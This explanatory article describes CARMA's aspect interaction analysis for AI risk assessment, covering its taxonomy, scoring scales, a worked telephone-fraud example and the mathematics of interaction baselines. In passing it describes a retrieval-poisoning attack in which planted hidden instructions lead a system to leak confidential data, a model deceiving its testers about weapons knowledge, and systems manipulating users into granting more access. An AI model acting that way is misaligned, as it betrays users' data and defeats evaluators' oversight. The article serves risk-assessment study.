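# Aspect interaction analysis in AI risk assessment: how capabilities, knowledge and access combine to create risks

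## What an aspect is and how two aspects can interact

Aspect interaction analysis is a step in AI risk assessment in which assessors take two features of an AI system, such as something it can do and something it has access to, and ask what harm the two make possible together that neither makes possible alone. For example, a language model that has the knowledge to break into computer networks can at most instruct a person if it can only print text in a chat window. A model with an open connection to a company's network but no knowledge of computer security also poses little risk of a break-in. A model with both the knowledge and the connection could carry out the break-in itself.

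The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), an American nonprofit, devised aspect interaction analysis as part of a larger framework, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI. The framework first became public as a spreadsheet, and its release table dates the first test version to 21 October 2024 and the second to 19 November. Early in 2025, *Introducing Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Casheekar and Mallah) listed aspect interaction analysis among the framework's methods. That April, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) described it more fully, in about half a page.

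Wisakanto and colleagues added it because they found existing practice inadequate. They reviewed six kinds of assessment, including benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and the scaling policies in which AI companies set out when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. They argue that the scaling policies concentrate on a few narrow threats and overlook interactions among capabilities. They also object that the results of different methods are kept separate, so assessors miss risks that are visible only when two findings are considered together. Wisakanto and colleagues are proponents of probabilistic risk assessment, and in their comparison table they rate it "high" on seven of nine criteria and "low" on one, enforcing objectivity.

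### Probabilistic risk assessment in outline

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely an accident is, and how severe, by working through the sequences of events that could produce it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used it on power plants since the 1970s. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Analysts first name the outcome they want to prevent, such as damage to the fuel in a reactor core. They then list the initiating events that could lead there, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often each occurs. For each initiating event they look for the combinations of further failures, a pump and a valve for instance, that would turn it into the outcome. Event trees trace the plant's response forward from the initiating event. Fault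 trees show which combinations of failures would disable a whole system. The arithmetic is simple:

frequency of the outcome = frequency of the initiating event × sum of the probabilities of all failure sequences that lead from it to the outcome

When several initiating events can lead to the same outcome, analysts add up their contributions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the pump and the valve each fail one time in 100, and the core is damaged only if both fail. If the two failures are independent, they coincide one time in 10,000, so core damage by this route would be expected once in ten million years. If the pump and valve also share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, a single fault can disable both, and the expected interval falls to about one million years. The analysts therefore pay particular attention to problems that can disable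 more than one component at once.

The method's early history was uneven. According to NASA (2018), Boeing and Bell Labs developed fault trees around 1960 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons. Wisakanto and colleagues date the method's rise in aerospace to the Apollo program, but by NASA's account the agency tried the technique on Apollo, judged the estimated risk too high, and set quantitative assessment aside until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The first large nuclear study appeared in 1975. Its summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data allowed, and the NRC disavowed the summary after an outside review. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had named small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident.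 In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the historian Thomas Wellock observes that fault trees were good at exposing unexpected weaknesses, but that the odds they produced were realistic only with enough data and with engineers imaginative enough to think of the important sequences. Anyone who applies the method to AI should expect it to be better at finding weaknesses than at estimating probabilities, because even less data is available.

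A reactor consists of parts with known connections and, often, known failure rates, but nobody can yet take a neural network apart in the same way and assign each part a probability of failure. CARMA therefore divided the system by its characteristics, called aspects, instead of its components.

### The four categories and the taxonomy

An aspect is a feature of an AI system or its setting that assessors examine as a possible source or site of risk. CARMA sorts aspects into four categories.

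| Category | What it covers | Example of an aspect | Aspects listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Deductive reasoning | 32 |
| Domain knowledge | What the system knows about a field in which knowledge can enable harm | Life and environmental sciences | 5 |
| Affordances | What the system's surroundings let it do | Tool accessibility | 6 |
| Impact domains | The part of individual life, society or the biosphere where harm finally occurs | Societal infrastructure and institutions | 18 |

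Capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances are source aspects, because a risk can start from them. A risk pathway is the chain of steps from a source aspect to an impact domain. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate one with a system that answers questions by searching a store of documents. The source aspect is the system's ability to take in outside documents without supervision. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system adds it to the store. Later, while answering an ordinary query, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to an outsider. The harm falls in the impact domain of individual privacy and security.

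The taxonomy has five levels: four categories at the top, then aspect groups, aspects, hazard clusters and individual hazards. One branch runs from the category of impact domains through the group "societal" and the aspect "societal infrastructure and institutions" to a hazard such as an AI-induced failure of the power grid. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* sets out the top three levels, with 61 aspects in ten groups. The entries at the bottom two levels are only illustrations, and assessors have to supply the hazards that fit the system they are assessing. For the sources of risk, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that assessors borrow from catalogues in other fields. For example, phishing, a standard entry in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of cyberattack techniques, could be filed under psychology and cognitive science as a hazard in which an AI system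 writes deceptive messages tailored to one victim.

CARMA deliberately lets the categories overlap, reasoning that strict boundaries would leave gaps. "Programmatic tool use", a capability, is clearly distinct from "tool accessibility", an affordance, because a system may be good at using software tools but have no access to any. It is harder to separate "procedural knowledge", which the taxonomy lists under capabilities, from knowledge of software engineering, which it lists under domain knowledge. If two aspects partly describe the same thing, an assessor who records a risk from the pair may be recording one risk twice.

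Other frameworks divide AI systems differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a governance framework for AI agents, defines a capability as an action that the system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources it has, such as running code or searching the internet. This definition combines skill and access into a single item, whereas CARMA's assessors would examine them as a pair. Whether a risk counts as an interaction therefore depends partly on how finely the assessor has divided the system.

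The four categories don't include people. CARMA's analysis treats an attacker as one of several mechanisms, such as "targeted misuse", that carry a risk along its pathway. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, treats model capabilities as sources of risk, but the risk itself as the result of how those capabilities interact with the behavior of threat actors and the weaknesses of real-world systems. Analyzing pairs of aspects covers only part of that interaction.

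### Three effects of a pair

For each pair, assessors look for three effects, and note what they find in a matrix provided for the purpose.

Two aspects together may create a new risk pathway. For example, a system that can write code but has nowhere to run it cannot delete a company's records until it gets permission to run commands on the company's servers.

An interaction between two aspects may amplify an existing risk. A system that writes convincing fraudulent messages can already help to cheat a few people. If it also had the speed and resources to send millions of messages, each fitted to its recipient, there would be many more victims.

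Combining two aspects may also change the kind of risk. Expert knowledge of weapons creates a risk of misuse, but if the model can also deceive its testers, its developers may believe it lacks that knowledge and release it without the necessary safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this example. It also gives another example of amplification, in which a model with expert knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is also persuasive, which could lower the barriers to an attack.

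The effects can be hard to tell apart. An employee could delete the records by pasting the first system's code into a terminal, so a strict assessor might say that the pathway already existed and server access only shortened it. Assessors have to write down the mechanism in any case, and it matters more than the label.

A more serious limitation is that all three effects increase risk, but two aspects together can also make a system safer than one of them alone would suggest. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves describe a system that plans well but understands side effects badly, and so carries out unsafe plans competently. If it understood side effects better, its planning skill would be less dangerous. An assessor who looks only for the three listed effects will not record this reduction in risk.

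To examine an aspect "alone", the framework uses bottleneck analysis, which raises that aspect to the highest level plausible for the system and holds all the others at their current levels. If a model already has access to a company's network, an assessor who studies only its security knowledge should therefore find the risk of a break-in without analyzing any pairs. The pairwise step is useful when two aspects could both increase, or when an assessor focused on one has forgotten the other. Measuring how much the pair adds is a separate problem, and the answer depends on the baseline.

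Wisakanto and colleagues base their general claim that combinations often produce more than the sum of their parts on systems theory, and offer no measurements. Their worked example has three aspects: advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. They write that together these could enable sophisticated attack planning that no subset would allow. The taxonomy yields far too many triples to examine one by one, and for combinations of three or more they recommend a catalogue of known and imagined threats.

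### Forerunners

The idea that dangerous capabilities matter most in combination is older than CARMA's framework. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offense, deception, long-horizon planning and the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers. They were concerned with extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several of the nine capabilities at once, but left the question of which combinations would be most dangerous to further research. Their rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its whole capability profile would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful ends of its own. They deliberately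 left generic skills such as web browsing off the list, though they granted that these could be relevant, whereas CARMA's taxonomy includes such skills.

Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a capability that a system lacks. Claims about what a system cannot do without a given aspect, such as the "no subset" claim about logical reasoning, security knowledge and privileged access, therefore hold only if no other person or system supplies that aspect. For example, a disgruntled administrator could provide privileged access by sharing a password.

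*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a January 2024 preprint by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the evaluation organization Apollo Research, describes the role of access in terms of affordances. It defines these as the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system, and uses them to distinguish three senses of "capability". Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now. For a system trained to browse the web, browsing is an absolute capability, but it isn't a contextual one without an internet connection. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do after obtaining more affordances for itself. The paper's example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could, with a web browser,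 find a calculator and get the sum right.

In Sharkey and colleagues' scheme, new affordances leave a system's absolute capabilities unchanged but enlarge the other two sets, so a developer can increase the harm the system might do without retraining it. They therefore recommend that auditors examine any proposal to widen a system's affordances. Knowledge can similarly come from outside the model. They note that a model with no skill in cyberattacks may acquire some if its operator puts the manual for an attack tool in its system prompt.

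Reachable capabilities also mean that an assessor cannot treat the list of aspects as fixed, because one affordance may lead to others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which takes its concept of affordances from Sharkey and colleagues, raises the possibility that advanced systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. In that case, a capability creates the affordance it then interacts with. When a task requires some access, the playbook proposes narrowing the permissions that come with that access.

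By 2026, advice to consider capabilities together was fairly common. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that several moderate abilities may support effective action within a suitable workflow, while a high score on a reasoning test does not show that a system can plan, use tools or adapt. It recommends that assessors examine both individual capabilities and how they interact in the deployed system. CARMA contributes a procedure for doing this, with a list of aspects to pair.

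### One system or several

"Interaction" has a second meaning in this field. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish risks that arise when capabilities combine inside one system from risks that arise when several AI systems meet, such as harmful coordination or unforeseen competition. Aspect interaction analysis deals with combinations of aspects in a single system and its setting. For example, two automated traders that sell when prices fall might each pass an assessment alone, yet each one's sales can trigger the other's until the price collapses. A table of one trader's aspects would not include the other trader's behavior. Wisakanto and colleagues leave modeling correlated failures across several systems to future research.

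The border is not perfectly sharp, because access to other AI systems can be an affordance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* lists the ability to prompt them as an example, alongside internet access and the ability to run code. An assessor can therefore pair the ability to instruct other AI agents with a capability such as long-term planning, and ask what a single system might accomplish by delegating. How those agents respond depends on their own capabilities, knowledge and access, which need a separate assessment.

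## How assessors work through the pairs

Most of the work in CARMA's spreadsheet, which it calls the workbook, concerns one aspect at a time. Assessors turn to pairs only after studying an aspect on its own, and only if they chose a version of the assessment that includes pairs.

### Choosing a protocol

Assessors begin by choosing one of eleven protocols, which CARMA calls Assessment Maturity Levels (AMLs). The shortest is a quick look at a limited range of topics, and the longest covers every aspect in detail. Each protocol has a three-digit code. A higher first digit means assessors divide the system more finely, a 2 in the middle means they examine pairs, and a 1 at the end means they also trace how a harm could spread through society. Five of the protocols include pairs.

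| Protocol | What assessors score | Do they trace the spread of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| AML-020 | Aspect groups | No |
| AML-120 | Aspect groups, with the aspects inside each group in mind | No |
| AML-121 | Aspect groups, with the aspects inside each group in mind | Yes |
| AML-220 | Individual aspects | No |
| AML-221 | Individual aspects | Yes |

PRA for AI recommends AML-120, with a team of assessors, as the balanced standard. The project's overview, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, describes the study of interactions as an additional analysis that assessors can do when they need it. An organization that wants to save time can therefore choose AML-010 or AML-110 and not analyze any pairs.

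AML-120 is faster than AML-220 because assessors score groups instead of individual aspects, but they can also miss more interactions. For example, "tool accessibility" and "speed and scale" both belong to the group "operational affordance", so assessors don't score them as a pair. A system that can reach a payment tool and act thousands of times a minute is more dangerous than one that can do only one of these, but assessors would have to notice that interaction while studying the one group. All five fields of high-risk knowledge also share a group, so assessors could miss a combination of biology and software engineering in the same way.

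Assessors then record the version of the system, how much access they had to it, the period the assessment covers (such as one year or five) and their assumptions. They can assess a single build or a whole product line, including versions that do not exist yet. These entries determine which pairs are worth examining. For example, one sample assumption in the workbook is that the system has no direct internet access. Assessors who accept it have no reason to pair internet access with anything, and their results no longer apply if the owner later connects the system to the internet.

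### Scenarios for a single aspect

The assessors now write risk scenarios for each aspect or group in turn. As in a reactor study, a scenario starts with an initiating event and follows the steps that lead to a harm. PRA for AI suggests initiating events such as a jailbreak, in which a user gets around the system's safeguards, or further training that changes the system's behavior. Assessors cannot write down every scenario, so they start with those they expect to be the most harmful.

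To find scenarios, assessors use bottleneck analysis, raising one aspect at a time. Suppose a telephone assistant is a mediocre persuader and can make a few hundred calls a day. An assessor studying persuasion imagines the most persuasive version that could plausibly exist within the scope of the assessment, still making a few hundred calls a day, and asks what new harm it could do. The assessor is looking for thresholds, points where a gradual improvement makes a different kind of harm possible.

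The workbook has nine-step scales to help assessors locate these thresholds. One scale covers "world model richness", roughly how well a system can predict what will happen. At level 3 the system can simulate the direct consequences of its own outputs, at level 5 it can reason about hypothetical situations and long-term effects, and at level 6 it can model how other intelligent agents might act. An assessor might decide that a system becomes useful for planning a large fraud only at level 6, because the planner has to anticipate the bank's investigators. The top of the scale is less useful. At level 8 the system extends its model into "abstract, transcendent or alternate planes of existence", and it is hard to think of a test for this.

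Assessors can also apply bottleneck analysis to impact domains. They hold the AI system fixed and imagine that society has become more vulnerable, for example because people have lost much of their ability to tell true news from false. They then ask which of the system's existing capabilities would become dangerous.

The other technique is competence-incompetence analysis, in which assessors consider how an AI system could cause harm by succeeding at something harmful and by failing at something useful. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from success, and they think these are harder to test for because standard measures such as accuracy count errors. In one of the workbook's success scenarios for the group "reasoning", a system combines knowledge from several fields to devise a new scam, which thieves use a handful of times to steal about $20 million. In a failure scenario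 for the same group, a system's flawed understanding of cause and effect leads to disastrous decisions in a financial market or a nuclear power plant.

Competence and incompetence can also combine to cause harm. In another sample scenario, people let a highly capable system govern large parts of the economy, and it occasionally misunderstands its goals and takes drastic, damaging actions. The workbook lists this scenario under incompetence, but the harm depends just as much on competence, because people wouldn't give that much control to a system that was obviously bad at the job. Assessors can therefore find an interaction at this stage, before they look at any pairs.

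### Scoring a scenario

Each scenario gets a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. The severity scale covers harms including deaths, financial damage, unemployment and environmental damage. The table below gives the minimum for two of these harms.

| Severity | CARMA's label | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | CARMA's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A $20 million theft |
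| 2 | Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The numbers of deaths come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. CARMA starts at 21 and multiplies successive members of the sequence:

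21; 21 × 34 = 714; 21 × 34 × 55 = 39,270; and so on

These products, rounded, are the minimums for levels 2, 3, 4 and upward. The steps grow from a factor of about 20 at the bottom of the scale to more than 140 at the top. Wisakanto and colleagues chose such a steep scale because the harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one. This makes the scale less useful for studying pairs, because an interaction can make a harm much worse without changing its level. A fraud that grows from $15 million to $150 million stays at severity 1, and a disaster that kills 400 million people instead of 4 million stays at severity 5.

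The likelihood level is the probability that a harm of that severity will happen within the assessment period. Level 8 means a chance of at least 1 in 10. Each level below it is ten times less likely, down to level 1, which covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Level 0 is for events with a chance below 1 in a trillion, which are effectively impossible. The published scale has no level for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

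Few people can guess the probability of a long chain of events, so assessors estimate each step separately and multiply the results. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple version:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if there is misuse)

The workbook then combines severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, using a fixed table.

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
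|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (at least 1 in 10) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 (at least 1 in 100) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 (at least 1 in 1,000) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 (at least 1 in 10,000) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 (at least 1 in 100,000) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 (at least 1 in 1 million) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 (at least 1 in 10 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
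| 1 (at least 1 in 100 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 (below 1 in a trillion) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published scales contain some mistakes. At severity levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the damage equals $10 million per death. At level 4 it is only $1 million per death, so its $40 billion damage minimum is probably a misprint for $400 billion. For unemployment, level 4 requires 12 million people out of work for a year or more, but level 5 requires only 15,000.

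CARMA's everyday examples for the likelihood levels have errors too. One example of level 6 is rolling a double six three times in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 46,656, which belongs at level 4. Two poker hands also appear to be swapped. The table puts a straight flush at level 5 and four of a kind at level 4, although a straight flush is much rarer. An assessor who used the dice example as a guide could score a severity 3 scenario as risk level 5 instead of 3. CARMA could correct these errors quickly, but until it does, the examples may mislead assessors.

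### From one aspect to two

After assessing an aspect on its own, the assessors turn to the Aspect Interaction Matrix, a table for tracking the pairs they have examined. They check the aspect against each of the others and ask whether the two together create a risk beyond those already found. If they find a meaningful interaction, they open a new scenario in the log. They explain the mechanism, say how it changes their estimates, and enter the highest severity and likelihood they consider justified. Wisakanto and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "meaningful", so the assessors must judge which pairs deserve a scenario.

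This example uses the telephone assistant and invented figures. Suppose criminals could take control of the assistant and use it to defraud people, at an average loss of $2,000 per victim. The assistant now makes 200,000 calls a year, and one call in 5,000 would succeed, so victims would lose $80,000 a year in total, which is too little to reach even severity 1.

The first aspect is "psychosocial navigation", which is PRA for AI's term for, roughly, the skill of reading people and influencing them. An assessor raises it to its plausible maximum, at which one call in ten succeeds, without changing the number of calls. The fraud's 20,000 victims then lose a total of $40 million. The other aspect is speed and scale. With 40 million calls a year but no improvement in persuasion, 8,000 victims lose a total of $16 million. If both aspects rise, the assistant makes 40 million calls, one in ten succeeds,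 and four million people lose a total of $8 billion.

| Scenario | Loss | Severity | Chance within a year | Likelihood | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosocial navigation alone | $40 million | 1 | 25% | 8 | 4 |
| Speed and scale alone | $16 million | 1 | 5% | 7 | 4 |
| Both together | $8 billion | 3 | 1.5% | 7 | 6 |

The assessors would write in the log that persuasion raises the share of calls that succeed, that scale raises the number of calls, and that the loss depends on the product of the two. This explanation is more useful than the score because it points to possible remedies. For example, the company could limit the number of calls without making the assistant less pleasant to talk to.

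The difference between 4 and 6 is also a poor measure of how much the pair adds. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $10 million for persuasion alone, $0.8 million for scale alone and $120 million for the pair, which is about eleven times the other two combined. In other scenarios, the higher score can go with the lower expected loss. A nearly certain loss of just under $200 million scores 4 and has an expected loss of almost $200 million, while a 1% chance of losing $7 billion scores 6 and has an expected loss of $70 million. The risk levels put scenarios in a rough order, so assessors shouldn't subtract one from another to measure an interaction.

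When assessors estimate the probability of a pair, they need to consider that the two aspects may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company will release the more persuasive version this year, and a 50% chance that it will add the extra capacity. If it does both, there is a 3% chance that criminals will take control and cause the $8 billion loss. If the company makes the two decisions separately, the chance that it does both is 25% and the chance of the loss is 0.75%, which gives likelihood 6 and risk level 5. If both changes are part of the same upgrade, the chance that it does both is 50% and the chance of the loss is 1.5%, which gives risk level 6. The upgrade has the same effect as the shared power supply in the reactor example. To score the pair correctly, the assessors need to know the company's release plans as well as what the assistant can do.

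Under AML-121 or AML-221, the assessors would then ask how the harm might spread. CARMA lists 26 mechanisms, called propagation operators, such as economic effects and the slow accumulation of small harms. After four million frauds, for instance, many people might stop answering calls from their banks and so miss genuine warnings about their accounts. The assessors would record this as another scenario with its own scores.

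### What the report card shows

At the end, the workbook produces a report card with a row for each aspect group. Single-aspect scenarios and pair scenarios have separate columns, and each type has a second column for scenarios that include the spread of harm. Each cell contains the highest risk level that assessors gave to any scenario of that kind in that group. The card also shows the highest level in the whole assessment.

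For the telephone assistant, the "richness of engagement" row, which includes psychosocial navigation, would show a 4 for single aspects and a 6 for pairs. If the assessors also entered the pair under speed and scale, the "operational affordance" row would show the same two numbers. A manager could see from these scores that the most serious risk comes from a combination, but would have to open the log to find out which one. If another aspect scored 7 on its own, the overall result would be 7, and the pair would not affect it.

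Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that averaging with milder risks does not hide a serious one. But the card looks the same whether there is one dangerous pair or ten. Suppose ten pairs each have a 1.5% chance of causing a severity 3 harm, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is about 14%. A single scenario with that probability would score 7, but the card shows 6. In a reactor study, analysts would add the ten contributions together.

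Adding the entries could count some risks more than once, because the aspects overlap. The telephone fraud, for example, could come up when assessors pair speed and scale with psychosocial navigation, with "socio-cultural actuation" or with knowledge of the social sciences. An assessor who added those three entries would count the fraud three times, whereas the maximum stays the same however often the fraud appears. The maximum is therefore safer, as long as readers understand that it describes the worst scenario and not the total risk.

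The workbook has two other outputs that partly make up for this. A table called the Tallied Risk Matrix counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so ten dangerous pairs would appear as ten entries. The output log keeps every completed scenario with the reasoning behind it, and readers need that log to tell whether ten entries are ten risks or ten versions of one risk. PRA for AI recommends reading the report card together with both, though a busy executive may well read only the card.

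### How far to trust the scores

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that almost every number in the workbook rests on someone's judgment. They note that people struggle to tell small probabilities apart, that the workbook's categories and examples may limit what an assessor imagines, and that another team might not reproduce the results exactly. They also warn that assessors without independent incentives could seriously distort an assessment.

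The method's main safeguard is documentation. For every scenario, assessors have to write down their evidence, their assumptions, possible biases and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong. A critic who doubts the 3% in the telephone example can find it in the log and dispute it, which is an advantage over an unexplained verdict of "high risk". But documentation only makes errors easier to find, and two teams could document their reasoning equally well and still end up two risk levels apart.

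They also recommend that teams make the assessment, with members first scoring each scenario independently. Where scores differ widely, members compare their reasoning and may revise their estimates. This procedure is adapted from the Delphi method, a long-established way of combining expert opinions. If differences remain, the team enters the highest estimate that a member can justify, to avoid underestimating the risk.

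This is a sensible precaution for a single scenario, but it makes assessments harder to compare. A larger team is more likely to include someone with a high estimate, so a team of eight will tend to report more risk than a team of three assessing the same system. Similarly, ten groups form 45 pairs, and the more scenarios assessors score, the more likely they are to overestimate at least one. Since the report card shows only the maximum, the column for pairs could be higher than the column for single aspects even if no two aspects interacted. A high score for a pair is convincing only if the assessors recorded a plausible mechanism in the log.

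Wisakanto and colleagues argue that the loss of precision is justified because it allows broader coverage. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a good argument for discovering risks, because a rough score is enough to show that a neglected pair deserves proper tests. But they also propose that regulators use the results to compare AI systems, and that a high enough risk level should trigger mandatory safeguards or stop a deployment. A difference of one level could then decide whether a company may release a product, and companies would reasonably expect a second team to arrive at the same level.

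A thorough assessment also requires a good deal of time from experts in several fields, and outside assessors of a commercial model may not get the access they need. These difficulties are greatest for AML-220 and AML-221, the detailed protocols that treat every pair of aspects separately.

### The state of the workbook

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published assessment of an AI system made with the workbook, and no study of whether different teams reach similar results. CARMA planned to release a new version with a more detailed taxonomy in June 2025, and PRA for AI listed a case study of a foundation model among the upcoming additions. In November 2025 the project's home page still offered the test version from a year earlier. In February 2026 PRA for AI still said it expected to add examples for the lower levels of the taxonomy, and its research papers page listed only the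 April 2025 preprint.

The available evidence about the workbook consists of opinions on its design. Wisakanto and colleagues report that experts from established fields of risk assessment reviewed the framework during its development. The reviewers liked how it breaks complex scenarios into steps, and they asked for exercises in which assessors could practice scoring before a real assessment. The framework also showed promise in identifying combinations of seemingly harmless capabilities that could get past ordinary controls. The feedback helped improve the workbook, but it does not show that assessors find more dangerous pairs with it than without it.

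In September 2026 *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* called the framework a "robust and defensible" method. Anna Katariina Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent endorsement. It also lists validating risk models and collecting expert estimates as open problems, and states that current methods cannot accommodate all the variables involved and their interactions.

A useful test would be for two teams to assess the same system separately and then compare which pairs they selected, what mechanisms they described and how they scored them. The comparison would be fairly easy because every team fills in the same log, and Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that the workbook could support studies of consistency between assessors.

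## What reasoning alone shows about combinations

When assessors record an interaction, they claim that two aspects together carry more risk than expected from each alone. Arithmetic can show what this claim means and which methods could miss such a risk, but not how often such interactions occur in real AI systems.

### Measuring the extra risk

Let f stand for the risk with a given set of aspects, for instance the probability that a company suffers a serious breach of its network within a year. For any two aspects X and Y:

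interaction = f(XY) − f(X) − f(Y) + f(none)

Here f(XY) is the risk with both aspects, f(X) and f(Y) are the risks with only one, and f(none) is the risk with neither. Criminals break into networks without help from AI, and this background risk is part of both f(X) and f(Y). Subtracting both removes it twice, so the formula adds f(none) back once.

Wisakanto and colleagues give logical reasoning (R), cybersecurity knowledge (K) and privileged access (A) as their example of a higher-order combination. They attach no numbers to it, so the figures below are invented.

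| Aspects the system has | Chance of a serious breach in a year | Breaches per 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 1 |
| R | 0.001 | 1 |
| K | 0.002 | 2 |
| A | 0.005 | 5 |
| R and K | 0.004 | 4 |
| R and A | 0.008 | 8 |
| K and A | 0.010 | 10 |
| R, K and A | 0.100 | 100 |

For knowledge and access, the interaction is 0.010 − 0.002 − 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.004. Suppose that 1,000 companies use a system with only the knowledge and another 1,000 use a system with only the access. Together they can expect seven breaches a year. If the first 1,000 systems have both aspects and the other 1,000 have neither, the companies can expect eleven. The number of systems with each aspect is the same, but there are four more breaches because the two aspects are in the same systems. Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, similarly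 describe two risk factors as independent if the number of cases does not depend on how far they act together.

The same calculation gives 0.002 for reasoning and knowledge, and 0.003 for reasoning and access. For three aspects, the formula subtracts the pairs and adds back the single aspects:

three-way interaction = f(RKA) − f(RK) − f(RA) − f(KA) + f(R) + f(K) + f(A) − f(none)

With the figures in the table, this comes to 0.085. Adding the background risk of 0.001, the separate effects of the three aspects (0, 0.001 and 0.004) and the three pair interactions gives 0.015, which is 0.085 less than the true risk of 0.1. An assessor who knew the risk of every single aspect and every pair would therefore forecast 15 breaches per 1,000 companies, when the true number is 100.

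Pairs can be misleading in real data too. Katsoulis and colleagues examined three risk factors for death among 15,903 Greek women: smoking, obesity and low adherence to a Mediterranean diet. For each pair of factors, in women without the third, the joint effect was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate effects. But the three-way interaction was positive, and about twice as large as the death rate of women with none of the three. The estimates are very imprecise (the 95% interval for the three-way term runs from zero to almost four times that death rate), so the study illustrates the pattern but doesn't establish it.

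### The choice of baseline

The formula above uses an additive baseline, under which the effects of two aspects add up if they do not interact. Under a multiplicative baseline, they multiply. In the table, knowledge doubles the background risk and access multiplies it by five, so the multiplicative baseline for the pair is ten times the background risk, or 0.010, which matches the table. Knowledge and access therefore have a positive interaction on the additive scale and none on the multiplicative scale. Two assessors who use different baselines could agree about every breach and still disagree about whether there is "synergy".

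The additive and multiplicative baselines could even give opposite directions for the interaction. If the risk with knowledge and access were 0.008, the additive interaction would still be positive, at 0.002, but the risk would be below the multiplicative prediction. *Annual Research Review*, an article on the causes of developmental disorders, warns of such reversals and describes the multiplicative baseline as appropriate when causes act at successive stages of one process.

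The telephone fraud from the previous section is a process of this kind, because the assistant has to reach people and then persuade them. Better persuasion alone multiplied the loss by 500, more calls alone multiplied it by 200, and the two together multiplied it by 100,000, which is 500 × 200. An assessor using a multiplicative baseline would therefore report no interaction in an $8 billion fraud. That describes the mechanism correctly, since each aspect affects only its own stage, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release the assistant.

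A third possibility is the independence baseline, which treats each aspect as a separate route to harm and asks how likely it is that at least one route succeeds. To find out, assessors multiply the chances of escaping harm. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* describes this model as "multiplicative in the complement". For knowledge and access:

expected risk = 1 − (1 − f(K)) × (1 − f(A)) / (1 − f(none)) = 0.005996

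The additive baseline predicts 0.006, so the choice of baseline makes almost no difference for rare events, but it matters for common ones. Suppose there is no background risk, and two aspects cause a minor data leak with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The additive baseline predicts a probability of 1.3, which is impossible, while the independence baseline predicts 0.88. If the true figure is 0.88, the additive formula shows a large negative interaction, but only because a company where both aspects would have caused a leak is counted once. Assessors who want to know whether two aspects work through separate mechanisms should therefore use the independence baseline.

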